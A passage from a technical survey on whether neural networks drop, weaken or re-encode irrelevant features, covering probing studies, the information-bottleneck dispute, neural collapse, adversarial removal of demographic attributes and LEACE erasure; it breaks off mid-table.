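The argument is weaker for a feature that doesn't start in a linear code. Whether two particular pixels differ is an XOR in the raw image, and the presence of most kinds of object is a far more complicated function of the pixels. For such features, the network needs extra computation to produce a linear code. If it has no use for the feature, it can leave it in its original form, so a probe may find a "hidden" feature that the network never re-encoded.

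Storing b in a hidden code also requires nothing extra if later layers need both of its ingredients, c and r, for other purposes. Disc colour in the Othello network was an example. Otherwise, a network hides b only if something favours the non-linear form itself, such as a narrow layer where that form saves dimensions or a penalty on readable features.

### What training does to the shape of a class

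If linear codes are the easiest to read, training should simplify the shapes of the classes that a network has to separate. Naitzat and colleagues tested this in more than 10,000 experiments. In the simplest of their artificial data sets, one class consisted of nine discs and the other of the surrounding area, a larger disc with nine holes. Another data set contained nine pairs of linked solid rings, and a third had nine sets of nested balls and shells. The researchers trained networks until the networks misclassified at most about 0.01% of new points. At each layer, they estimated the Betti numbers by joining neighbouring points in a sample and counting the resulting pieces and holes.

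The numbers fell from layer to layer, and by the output nearly every class was a single piece with no holes. They fell fastest in ReLU networks, and more slowly with tanh, where they sometimes rose. ReLU can merge points directly because it sets negative activations to zero. In exact arithmetic, applying tanh to each activation is a homeomorphism, which preserves topology, so Naitzat and colleagues attribute the changes it makes to rounding errors. Networks with fewer layers did most of the simplifying in their last few layers.

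The results on real images are less clear. When the researchers joined only close neighbours, the Betti numbers for handwritten zeros added up to 525 in the input. In a ReLU network with ten units per layer, this total fell to 199 after the first layer, 27 after the third and 1 after the sixth. But when they joined points over longer distances, the total was already 1 in the input. The fall from 525 may therefore mostly reflect small gaps between clusters of similar images.

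The artificial data also contain an irrelevant feature: which of the nine discs a point comes from. The network only has to recognise whether a point lies in any of them. The class forms nine separate pieces in the input, and the network has joined them into one by the output. This fits the prediction that networks don't keep useless distinctions in elaborate codes. But that one piece could still have nine distinguishable regions, so the Betti numbers alone cannot establish that the network has dropped the identity of the disc. Naitzat and colleagues did not probe for it.

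A more local measure comes closer to detecting lost information. *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (Beshkov and Einevoll, 2024) uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear map, plus a constant, within each. The rank of that map is the number of independent directions it preserves. If the rank is lower than the number of directions in which the data vary, the map sends different inputs to the same point, and no probe can tell those inputs apart.

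Beshkov and Einevoll trained a network on handwritten digits, with layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 units. Before training, the rank around a test image averaged about half the layer's width. After training, it was near the bottom of the 7 to 13 range that earlier work gives for the dimension of the digit images. The rank fell much less for random noise. The true dimension of the images is uncertain, so it is unclear how much information the network destroyed, but it clearly discarded far more directions than an untrained one.

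What the network discarded depended on the task. In another experiment, networks received 20 numbers and had to either estimate the exact sum of their squares or identify which of a few equal-sized groups the sum fell into. Training reduced the average number of active units when there were two or three groups, but increased it when the task required the exact value. The coarser task thus left fewer directions open, as one would expect if networks discard distinctions that the task does not require.

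Folding can change topology even where the rank is full, contrary to Beshkov and Einevoll's claim that topology can change only where the rank is low. The map (|x|, |y|) has full rank inside every quarter of the plane, but it turns a circle into an arc by laying the quarters on top of one another. A network can therefore merge inputs in ways that local rank does not detect, so low rank is only a partial test of what the network has dropped.

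### How late a feature becomes readable

Features in real images differ in how much computation it takes to put them into a linear code. Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured this for 10,000 features of a ResNet50, a residual network that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds. They defined each feature z as a direction in the last layer before the output. At each of n earlier points in the network, they calculated how much V-information a linear probe could extract about it, and scored its complexity as

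K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iᵥ(aₗ → z),

where aₗ stands for the activations at point l. A feature that linear probes can read from the start has a low score, and one that becomes readable only near the end has a high score.

Colours, simple lines and blurred backgrounds were among the simplest features, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. After an early layer computed them, simple features mostly passed along the direct paths of the residual network with little change. Complex features formed gradually over many layers. They also tended to appear later in training (a correlation of about 0.5) and to have less influence on the output.

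During training, the most influential features became readable at earlier layers. This fits the view that a network puts useful features into a form that later layers can read easily. But all 10,000 features were defined as directions in the last layer, so the sample excluded any feature that was still encoded only non-linearly there. Fel and colleagues also point out that their score is based on the assumption that each layer makes features as linearly readable as it can, which is clearly false early in training. The results therefore give evidence about the computation needed to produce a linear code, but little about how often networks leave features in non-linear ones.

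### Measuring the cost of reading in bits

A probe's accuracy does not measure how hard the feature was to read. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this by the description length of the labels. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender uses a probe to transmit the feature's value for each example. The description length is the number of bits sent, which depends on the probe's complexity as well as its errors. Voita and Titov calculated it with a noisy-weight code and with a prequential code.

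They tested the measure on ELMo, a language model whose first layer represents each word separately and whose next two layers use context. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. The other was Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag.

| Layer | Accuracy: part of speech | Accuracy: random tags | Kilobits: part of speech | Kilobits: random tags |
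|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At the word layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real part-of-speech tags, yet the random tags took over 100 kilobits more to send. The prequential code gave similar totals. One probe began with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. After pruning during training, it kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags at the word layer, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten versions of the probe, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

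This measure could distinguish unhelpful features that are still easy to decode from those that a strong probe can decode only with great effort. However, it measures the effort a new probe needs, and the network's later layers may already contain the units that decode the feature.

The answer also depends on what the description length includes. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed that the feature is the parity of some of 64 stored bits. Alice then only has to state which ones, which takes 6 bits for a single one, 11 for a pair and 32 for a set of eight. The shortest description of a deeply hidden feature, which depends on eight stored bits, is therefore only 26 bits longer than that of a linear feature, which depends on one. But a probe trained by gradient descent might need a vast number of examples to find the same eight bits, and its prequential code would be correspondingly long. Description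 length is therefore a strong argument against such complex encodings only if it includes the difficulty of learning them.

### Codes that are non-linear for a reason

Minimising description length can even favour codes that look wasteful, such as one that spreads two numbers over 100 units. Zemel and Hinton, in *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, trained a network to reproduce small images of a shape at random positions. Each of its 100 hidden units had an adjustable location on an imaginary map. If the active units form a bump of standard shape on the map, a sender can describe all 100 activations by giving the two coordinates of the bump's centre, plus a correction for any misfit. After training on 400 images, each unit responded only to shapes near a particular position, and its activation fell off smoothly with distance.

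This is the reverse of what one might expect from a cost on parameters, because Zemel and Hinton's objective counted the bits for the activations and for errors in the reproduced image, but not for the weights. It also built in the preference for bumps. Zemel and Hinton note that the same principle would favour codes without redundancy if Alice had to send each activation separately.

A linear probe can also read this kind of code. Each activation is a curved function of position, but the activations sum to 1, so averaging the units' locations, weighted by activation, gives a good estimate of the bump's centre. Zemel and Hinton also describe an extension that would count the bits needed to send every coordinate of the map. A coordinate that never varies would need no bits, so the network could save bits by removing variation it did not need, and the principle would again favour dropping unhelpful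 features.

Some small recurrent networks learn a code that linear probes do miss. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running set of activations as memory. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained gated recurrent units, a common type, to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. Networks with 48 or 64 units distinguished the positions in the sequence by the size of the activations rather than their direction. The paper compares this code to the layers of an onion, because any direction through the activations cuts across several layers.

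Each item has its own scale, much as in the code Elhage and colleagues used to pack two numbers into one. Such a code suits a network that has to produce the items in order anyway, because the network can read one item, subtract it and then read the next. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 units instead learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although they were also compatible with the onion mechanism. This suggests that the small networks used the non-linear code because they lacked space for a linear one. The experiment shows how a network may pack useful features, but it gives no example of a network hiding a useless one, because the task required every token.

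Features that repeat in a cycle may suit a circle. The usual example for language models is the day of the week. Suppose a layer places day d at the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

On a circle, the seven days take two dimensions instead of seven. One matrix can move any day three days ahead by rotating it three sevenths of a turn, and Sunday leads back to Monday without a special rule. The code is curved, but a linear probe can still pick out any single day, because a straight line can separate one corner of a regular heptagon from the other six. The probe can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, since the two groups alternate around most of the circle. As in the Othello network, whether the code counts as hidden depends on which labels the probe has to predict.

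### A network built to hide a feature

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* provides a working example of a disc inside a ring. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a small network to predict eight yes-or-no features of short texts. It designed the network so that one layer stores seven of the features linearly and the eighth in another form, which participants had to identify. The network shows that a hidden code can work, but because BlueDot designed it to use one, it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce such a code.

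In a post, one participant identified the eighth feature as whether the text mentions a country. A linear probe on the layer's 64 activations predicted it with about 0.45 accuracy, slightly worse than guessing, while a non-linear probe restricted to a plane reached about 0.97. On this plane, texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie farther out. The direction from the centre encodes other features, including whether the text mentions food.

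The participant also tested whether the network uses this distance. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer 82% of the time, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it 99% of the time. The other seven answers changed about 1% of the time.

The layer's ReLU was the last step in hiding the feature. Just before it, the network had two copies of the feature, a linear one and one based on distance. The linear copy was almost entirely in 53 units whose values were negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU erased it by setting them to zero. The next layer then had to turn distance back into a linear code. Each of the 16 units most important for this responded to points beyond a line across the plane, and the lines faced outwards in different directions. Together the units approximated the distance from the centre, just as three units can tell an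 ideal disc from the ring around it. If the linear copy had survived, the next layer could have read the feature with a single weighted sum.

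## What remains of irrelevant features after ordinary training

The arguments so far give no reason to expect ordinary training to hide a feature that never helped the task and that nobody penalises. Whether training would remove the feature is less clear. A crowded layer or a weight penalty in a plain network makes removal more likely, but a residual network can carry the feature without using any weights.

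Some researchers have estimated how much information about the whole input a layer retains as training proceeds. Others have probed for a specific feature they knew to be irrelevant.

### The dispute over a compression phase

The information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and others introduced in 1999, describes a layer that keeps only what the task requires. If X is the input, Y the label and T the layer's activations, the ideal layer minimises

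I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y),

where β sets the value of a bit about the label relative to a bit about the input. Like Achille and Soatto's minimal activations, the ideal layer drops an irrelevant feature rather than hiding it.

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) claimed that ordinary training approaches this ideal without an added penalty. The networks received 12 bits, one for each of 12 points on a sphere, and had to give a yes-or-no answer that stayed the same when the sphere was rotated. The 4,096 possible inputs form 64 groups whose members differ only by a rotation. Identifying the group takes at most 6 bits, so at least 6 of the input's 12 bits of information are irrelevant to the answer.

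The networks had up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. They used the tanh function, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. To estimate I(X; T), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's activations into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training had two phases. The layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. The researchers attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Once the training error is small, the differences between batches outweigh the average slope of the loss, and the weights drift at random among settings that keep the error low. In their view, this drift erases information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label.

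In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with tanh but not with ReLU. In the ReLU layers, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training. They also trained tanh networks on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness of sampling batches, and found about the same compression.

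A model with one unit illustrates the difference between tanh and ReLU. Suppose the input x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the activation is tanh(wx). When w = 1, the activations spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the estimated information about x is about 4.9 bits. When w = 10, most activations fall into the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to about 2.0 bits. As w grows further, the estimate approaches 1 bit, which is the information in the sign of x. Because tanh is invertible, x can still be recovered from the exact activation at any nonzero w. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which lowers the estimate for a tanh network even if the network has discarded nothing. ReLU has no upper limit, so large positive activations do not collect near a maximum value as they do with tanh.

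*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) generalized the objection. If a network adds no noise and uses an invertible activation function such as tanh, I(X; T) is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, for almost all weights. In the experiment with 4,096 inputs, the true value was therefore 12 bits throughout training. With small enough bins, the estimate is also 12 bits and the compression phase disappears.

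The binned estimate does, however, track how tightly a network's activations cluster. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every unit, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. In these noisy networks, I(X; T) fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. One of their examples has four equally common inputs, three from one class and one from another. If all four can be distinguished, the activation contains 2 bits about which input the unit received. If training brings the three together until the noise makes them indistinguishable, only 0.81 bits remain. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in networks without noise, and showed that the binned estimate tracks it there.

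In the terms used for the tiles, the compression phase is therefore evidence that networks weaken irrelevant features rather than drop them. Red and blue circles move closer together, but a precise enough probe can still separate them. The networks may work as well without the lost precision. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left validation errors at about 50, the same as without noise, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised them to about 2,200.

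Later work has not ended the dispute. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reported both phases on handwritten digits with a different estimator of the information, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprinted the original paper with its two-phase claim unchanged. But a better estimator cannot reveal compression in a noiseless tanh network, because the information itself does not change. Two 2026 studies that bear on irrelevant features, described below, use probes instead of estimating total information.

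We also can't tell what happens to one feature from total information, as another experiment by Saxe and colleagues illustrates. They trained a deep linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. To get finite values, they calculated the information as if the activations contained a fixed amount of noise. The total rose during training, but the information about the irrelevant inputs first rose and then fell. It fell while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

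This fall need not mean that the network dropped the irrelevant inputs. The information also falls if the relevant inputs' contribution to the hidden activations grows and masks that of the irrelevant ones. If the hidden layer has as many units as there are inputs, as in the paper's other linear networks, its weights normally form an invertible matrix. A linear probe on the noiseless activations could then recover every irrelevant input exactly.

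### Probing for shape, texture and colour

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour while the other two features varied independently of the one being classified. Their Trifeature dataset has 100,000 images, 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. The shape varies in position, and the shape and texture vary in angle. They used seven values of each feature for training, so a random guess is right 14.3% of the time.

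The experiment used two image networks, AlexNet (a plain network) and ResNet-50 (a residual one). After training, each network was frozen, and linear probes were trained on its upper layers to predict all three features. The images for the probes also combined the features independently, so a probe could not predict colour from shape. Any accuracy above 14.3% on an irrelevant feature therefore reflects information about that feature itself.

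Probes also decoded features from untrained networks, whose weights are random. They decoded colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but shape was harder to decode and texture harder still. In a second data set, each image showed a large letter made up of copies of a smaller letter, with 23 possible answers and a chance level of 4.3%. Linear probes identified both letters with over 60% accuracy from the same layer of an untrained AlexNet and about 25% from an untrained ResNet-50.

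Without this baseline, above-chance probe accuracy after training could be mistaken for evidence that the network learned about a feature its task didn't require. Suppose a probe reads texture with 40% accuracy, well above chance, from a network trained to classify colour. If a probe on the untrained network scores 60%, training has made texture harder to read, and the 40% is a remnant of what the random weights passed along. If it scores 20%, training has made texture easier to read.

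Hermann and Lampinen found the first of these patterns. In both kinds of network and on both data sets, the feature that mattered for the task became more decodable than in the untrained network, unless it was already at the maximum. The irrelevant features became less decodable but stayed above chance. In AlexNet, they were most decodable in the last convolutional layer and less so in each of the next two layers. Untrained networks showed the same decline across layers, so training does not account for all of it.

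Training weakened the irrelevant features but did not remove them entirely, which contradicts the simplest version of both predictions. The features would have stayed intact if gradient descent changed only what the task required and those changes had no side effects, and we would expect them to disappear if training minimised the number of features. The decline in ResNet-50 is the more surprising one, because a residual network can keep a feature without any weights.

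The experiments do not show what caused the decline. AlexNet's last two hidden layers had only 29 units each, which may have been too few to retain every feature. Another possible cause is weight decay, which had a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. With plain gradient descent, about 4,900 training steps at these settings would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.015%. But Hermann and Lampinen used the optimiser Adam, which in its usual form rescales the weight-decay penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so it can shrink an unused weight much faster. Training can also make an irrelevant feature relatively weaker by strengthening the relevant one.

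Much of the structure from the random starting weights survived training. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by checking which pairs of images produced similar activations in each. A network trained on one feature resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different feature.

### Easy features at the expense of hard ones

Hermann and Lampinen also made two features match perfectly in the training images, so that every triangle was red, for example, and either feature alone was enough to predict every label. After training, colour was much more decodable than shape when those two matched, and shape was more decodable than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training.

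When one feature determined the label and the other only correlated with it, the second was usually no easier to decode than in the untrained network, and often harder. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the two features matched in 90% of images, when the second became slightly easier to decode. This fits the description-length argument, in which a feature's value depends on what it adds to the other features rather than on its own correlation with the label. It does not establish that networks minimise description length, since gradient descent may instead build on whichever features are easiest to decode when training starts.

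In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a network with several hidden layers on strings of 32 bits. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could compute, and the other half contained a hard feature, the XOR of two bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. The hard feature was then difficult to decode, although using it would have improved the network's predictions.

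Here Hermann and Lampinen did use non-linear probes, with 64 hidden units and 2,048 training examples. These probes did only slightly better than linear ones, and their accuracy on the hard feature also fell sharply as the easy feature became more predictive. So the network had not re-encoded the hard feature in a non-linear form that such probes could decode well.

However, linear probes could still decode a single input bit from either half of the input with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature in that half did not help predict the label. If probes could decode both bits of the XOR this accurately and their errors were independent, combining the two guesses would give the correct value of the hard feature 68% of the time. That would reflect leftover information about the raw input rather than a new encoding of the feature.

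How strongly a network represents a feature is also a poor guide to whether it uses the feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of an input, with a separate output for each. In the simplest case, the easy feature was a single input bit and the hard one was the parity of four other bits. By the end of training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

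Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. The easy feature accounted for far more than the hard one. Its share kept growing after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. The two directions with the most variation contained almost no information about the hard feature. When they trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

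All the features in that study were useful, so it does not measure what happens to irrelevant ones. But it does show that a common shortcut for finding them, examining only the directions with the most variation, is unreliable. A researcher who used it would conclude that the network had discarded the parity feature, although one of the network's outputs depended entirely on that feature. Conversely, an irrelevant feature that is easy to read may take up a large share of a layer.

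### Features with no immediate use in language models

Language models seem to violate the prediction that training builds no code for a useless feature, because they contain many features that don't help to predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced where such features come from. A transformer keeps separate activations for each position in a text and applies the same weights at every position. Its attention mechanism also lets later positions read the activations of earlier ones. A feature at position i can therefore arise from three parts of the gradient:

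- The *direct* part comes from predicting the token right after position i.
- The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions that use the activations at position i.
- The *shared* part comes from predictions that do not depend on those activations but train the same weights.

These parts add up to the whole gradient. To measure their effects on a feature, Rofin and colleagues trained a network and found the feature's direction with a linear probe. They then repeated the training run exactly and calculated at every step how far each part moved the activations along that direction towards their final values.

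They applied this to a network that predicts legal Othello moves. At any point in a game, some squares of the board affect which moves are legal next and others do not. Linear probes read the squares that mattered more accurately than the others, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each part's total influence, where positive numbers mean that it helped to build the feature:

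| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares with no effect on the next move, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the network still learned them, mainly through the shared part. Training has to build weights that read these squares because they matter at other points in the game. Those weights operate at every position, so the network needs no extra parameters to read a square where it is useless. It would need additional weights to detect when the square is irrelevant and stop reading it.

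Rofin and colleagues also removed parts of the gradient during training. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated its most common tokens. Tracking the most common token so far doesn't help predict the first half, because those tokens are random, but networks still represented it there. The representation was most fragile when the researchers blocked the pre-cached part of the gradient and also gave the two halves separate weights, so that the second half could no longer influence the first through shared weights.

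Most features that a language model represents but that don't help its current prediction are therefore useful at a later position or in another text. If a feature helps no prediction anywhere, none of the three parts would reward building a code for it. This agrees with the argument from limited resources.

### Directions that the output ignores

A trained network's last hidden layer usually has more dimensions than its output, so some directions in that layer don't affect the output. An irrelevant feature could remain there. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) examined these directions with "passive probes", which are weighted sums whose weights they chose at random before training and never changed. In a stricter version, they removed every component that the final output weights use.

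The property they looked for was not a feature such as colour but the difficulty of each example, defined as the error that the fully trained network would make on it. They compared 256 passive probes with ordinary linear probes that they refitted throughout training. The table gives the average squared correlation with difficulty, before and after training:

| Task | Passive probes | Refitted linear probes |
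|---|---|---|
| Estimating the orientation of surfaces | 0.018 → 0.026 | 0.093 → 0.187 |
| Classifying images | 0.002 → 0.002 | 0.011 → 0.189 |
| Filling in missing parts of images | 0.001 → 0.005 | 0.062 → 0.201 |

The correlations for passive probes are small partly because of geometry. If a layer varies equally in all of its 192 dimensions and a feature occupies one of them, a random direction has an average squared correlation of only 1/192, or about 0.005, with that feature, even though a fitted linear probe recovers it perfectly. A passive probe's score therefore depends on how much of the layer's variation a property accounts for, so a low score does not mean that the property is absent.

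The stricter probes matter more for irrelevant features. In the task of filling in images, their squared correlation with difficulty rose from 0.0007 to 0.0086, so information about difficulty built up in directions that could not affect the output. The loss does not depend on activations in those directions, but training changed them because the same earlier weights also produce the activations that do affect the output. A disconnected part of a layer can therefore gain information as well as lose it. Since difficulty depends on the task, these results don't establish what happens to features unrelated to the task.

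### Could the missing features be hidden?

The Trifeature experiments can't show whether training weakens a feature or re-encodes it in a non-linear form, because Hermann and Lampinen used only linear probes on their image networks. Telling these apart would require training both linear and non-linear probes on the trained and untrained networks. If training lowered only the linear probe's accuracy, it would have re-encoded the feature, but if it lowered both probes' accuracy by similar amounts, it would have weakened or removed the feature.

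The same limitation applies to the Othello squares, which Rofin and colleagues also probed linearly, and to most of the work on passive probes. The exception is Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with bit strings, where non-linear probes found little that linear ones had missed. But the hard feature in that experiment was useful and the network had failed to learn it, so it is not a clear case of an irrelevant feature. Achille and Soatto used a non-linear network in their test with irrelevant squares, but they had added a penalty on the information in the weights.

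Clustering is the strongest evidence against hiding because it does not depend on the choice of probe. Its extreme form is neural collapse, which appears when a classifier keeps training after it has fitted all its training labels. All training examples of a class then move towards a single point in the last layer before the output, as in the optimal networks of Súkeník and colleagues' theorem.

Collapse weakens an irrelevant feature in any code. In the linear tile code (s, c), red and blue circles are 2 units apart, and in the hidden code (s, s·c) they are also 2 units apart. If all circles move towards one point, this distance shrinks in both codes. Suppose it has shrunk to d, and the activations contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Even a probe that knows the tile is a circle can then identify its colour with an accuracy of at most

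Φ(d/2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, this is the same 58% as for the weakened code (s, 0.1c), but here the limit applies to non-linear probes too. A network that kept colour in a strong hidden code could not show neural collapse, because its circles would still form two separate clusters.

This argument has limits. Collapse is never complete after finite training, and without noise a probe can magnify any remaining difference. Researchers usually measure the spread within classes relative to the distance between them, and this ratio can fall because the classes move apart while the differences due to colour stay the same size. Collapse is also a property of the training examples in the last layers of a classifier, so new images may cluster less tightly and earlier layers may keep all the colour information.

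## What happens when training penalises a readable feature

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to hide a feature, but a penalty on readable features might. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used such penalties to keep attributes like gender and race out of a network's activations, so that later layers cannot base decisions on them. If the resource arguments are right, a network will drop a penalised attribute it does not need, but it might re-encode one it does need in a form the penalty does not detect.

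### Training against an adversary

The standard method trains two opponents together. An encoder turns the input into activations. From these, a task classifier predicts the label and an adversary predicts the attribute. The adversary's weights change to lower its own loss, L_adv, while the encoder and the task classifier change to lower

L_task − λ·L_adv,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the activations on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back, so the encoder learns to do the opposite of what would help the adversary.

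If the adversary always found the best predictor in its family V, its loss would equal the V-entropy of the attribute given the activations. The encoder would then be balancing task loss against V-information, which is zero whether the attribute is dropped or hidden from V, so the penalty doesn't favour dropping over hiding. Whether the encoder drops or hides the attribute depends on whether the task needs it and on how easily training can reach each solution.

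A real adversary can also fall behind the encoder. Suppose one unit holds u·c, where c is 1 for red tiles and −1 for blue ones, and the adversary multiplies it by a weight w to get its score for red. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−uw)). With λ = 1 and very small steps, training changes u in proportion to −w and w in proportion to u, so the point (u, w) circles the origin and u² + w² never changes. If both numbers are small, the adversary is right about every tile roughly half the time and wrong about every tile the rest of the time, so its accuracy averages about 50%. Yet a newly trained probe could read colour perfectly at almost any moment, because the direction that encodes colour keeps flipping but colour never disappears.

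### An attribute that survived its adversary

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether an attribute was gone when an adversary failed to predict it. The networks read tweets and predicted either sentiment, with labels inferred from emojis, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's race (using dialect as a proxy), gender and age group. Labels and attributes were balanced, so guessing was right 50% of the time and the task gave no direct reason to keep the attribute.

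After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its activations. It had the same design as the adversary, with one hidden layer, and learned from the same tweets. The table gives the accuracy on the attribute in each case:

| Task and attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | Adversary at the end of training | New classifier after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
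| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the new classifier's advantage over guessing when it predicted race in the sentiment task, but less than a quarter when it predicted gender or age. Accuracy on the main task fell by about 2 to 3 points in three of the four cases and rose slightly in the other.

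Another classifier from the adversary's family could recover the surviving information, so the adversary had failed to find a predictor that was available to it. Either it never found the attribute's remaining traces, or they changed faster than it could adapt. Elazar and Goldberg did not compare linear with non-linear classifiers, so the form of those traces is unknown.

Stronger adversaries helped, but none removed the feature completely. Elazar and Goldberg tried up to 8,000 hidden units instead of a few hundred, larger values of λ, and several adversaries at once. They also tried restarting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start, but neither improved on the other methods. If the adversary's slowness were the whole problem, a head start should have helped at least a little, so the explanation remains uncertain.

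Some of the apparent leak may also be an artefact. In *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) repeated the mention experiments and found that the new classifiers did poorly on fresh tweets. They concluded that these classifiers had relied on correlations specific to the original sample. This affects three of the four rows. The fourth is race in the sentiment task, for which Elazar and Goldberg had run their own check on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The classifier reached 59.7% on those tweets, more than on the original data.

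### When the probe picks out the wrong feature

An adversary can also penalise something other than the attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even under conditions that seem ideal for a probe: some units carry only the attribute, others carry only what the task needs, and a linear probe can identify the attribute perfectly from the first group alone.

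For example, suppose a person's activations are (m, g), where m is evidence about profession and g is evidence about gender. People of one gender are at (1, 1) or (−1, 2), and people of the other are at (−1, −1) or (1, −2). The boundary g = 0 separates the genders perfectly, but some people are only 1 unit from it. The boundary m + 2g = 0 also separates them, and everyone is about 1.34 units from it. A probe trained to maximise the margin, as logistic regression eventually does on separable data, therefore gives m half as much weight as g, even though using m doesn't improve its accuracy.

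Suppose we try to remove gender by projecting out the direction the probe found. This is one step of null-space projection, a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction. The projection changes the profession unit from m to 0.8m − 0.4g, so a classifier that reads only that unit, and previously ignored gender, now depends on gender. Further steps can delete all the remaining information. Kumar and colleagues point out that this undermines the inference in *Amnesic Probing*, which used such projections, because a model that gets worse after the projection may have lost a neighbouring feature rather than the property under study.

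They also prove a result for adversarial training in which the encoder can only apply a linear map to fixed activations. If the task label and the attribute agree on the examples nearest the task boundary, some encoder that still depends on the attribute gives the task classifier a wider margin than the encoder that removes the attribute. An adversary can fail to detect this remaining dependence. In the one-unit tile code s + 0.5c, for example, colour shifts every activation, but a probe with its threshold fixed at zero responds only to shape and gets colour right half the time. With its threshold at 1, it would be right 75% of the time.

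Kumar and colleagues tested null-space projection and adversarial training on three language tasks and a synthetic one. As the correlation between label and attribute grew, null-space projection removed more of the task's features, until the classifier did no better than chance. Even when the classifier didn't use the attribute at first, projection made it either use the attribute or lose accuracy. Adversarial training didn't fully remove the attribute, and on most data sets it left about as much as ordinary training did.

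Their proofs involve only linear maps and linear probes, so they give no example of a network building a non-linear code. In these proofs, the attribute survives in a linear mixture with the task's features. Removing it from such a mixture without damaging the task is difficult even when it has not been re-encoded non-linearly.

### Erasing an attribute after training

Another approach edits a trained network's activations without changing its weights. These edits measure how closely an attribute is tied to useful information, but they don't show whether training would drop the attribute or re-encode it.

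LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem about class averages, makes the smallest edit to a network's activations that stops every linear probe from beating a constant guess. It rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally and are uncorrelated, deletes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, it deletes only one direction. In a test on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, linear probes could then do no better than guess the person's gender, while accuracy on the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

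The guarantee does not extend to non-linear probes, as the tiles illustrate. Suppose that 80% of circles are red and 80% of squares are blue, and that the activations are (s, c). LEACE turns them into (s − 0.6c, 0), which puts the four kinds of tile at these positions:

| Tile | Share of all tiles | Position after LEACE |
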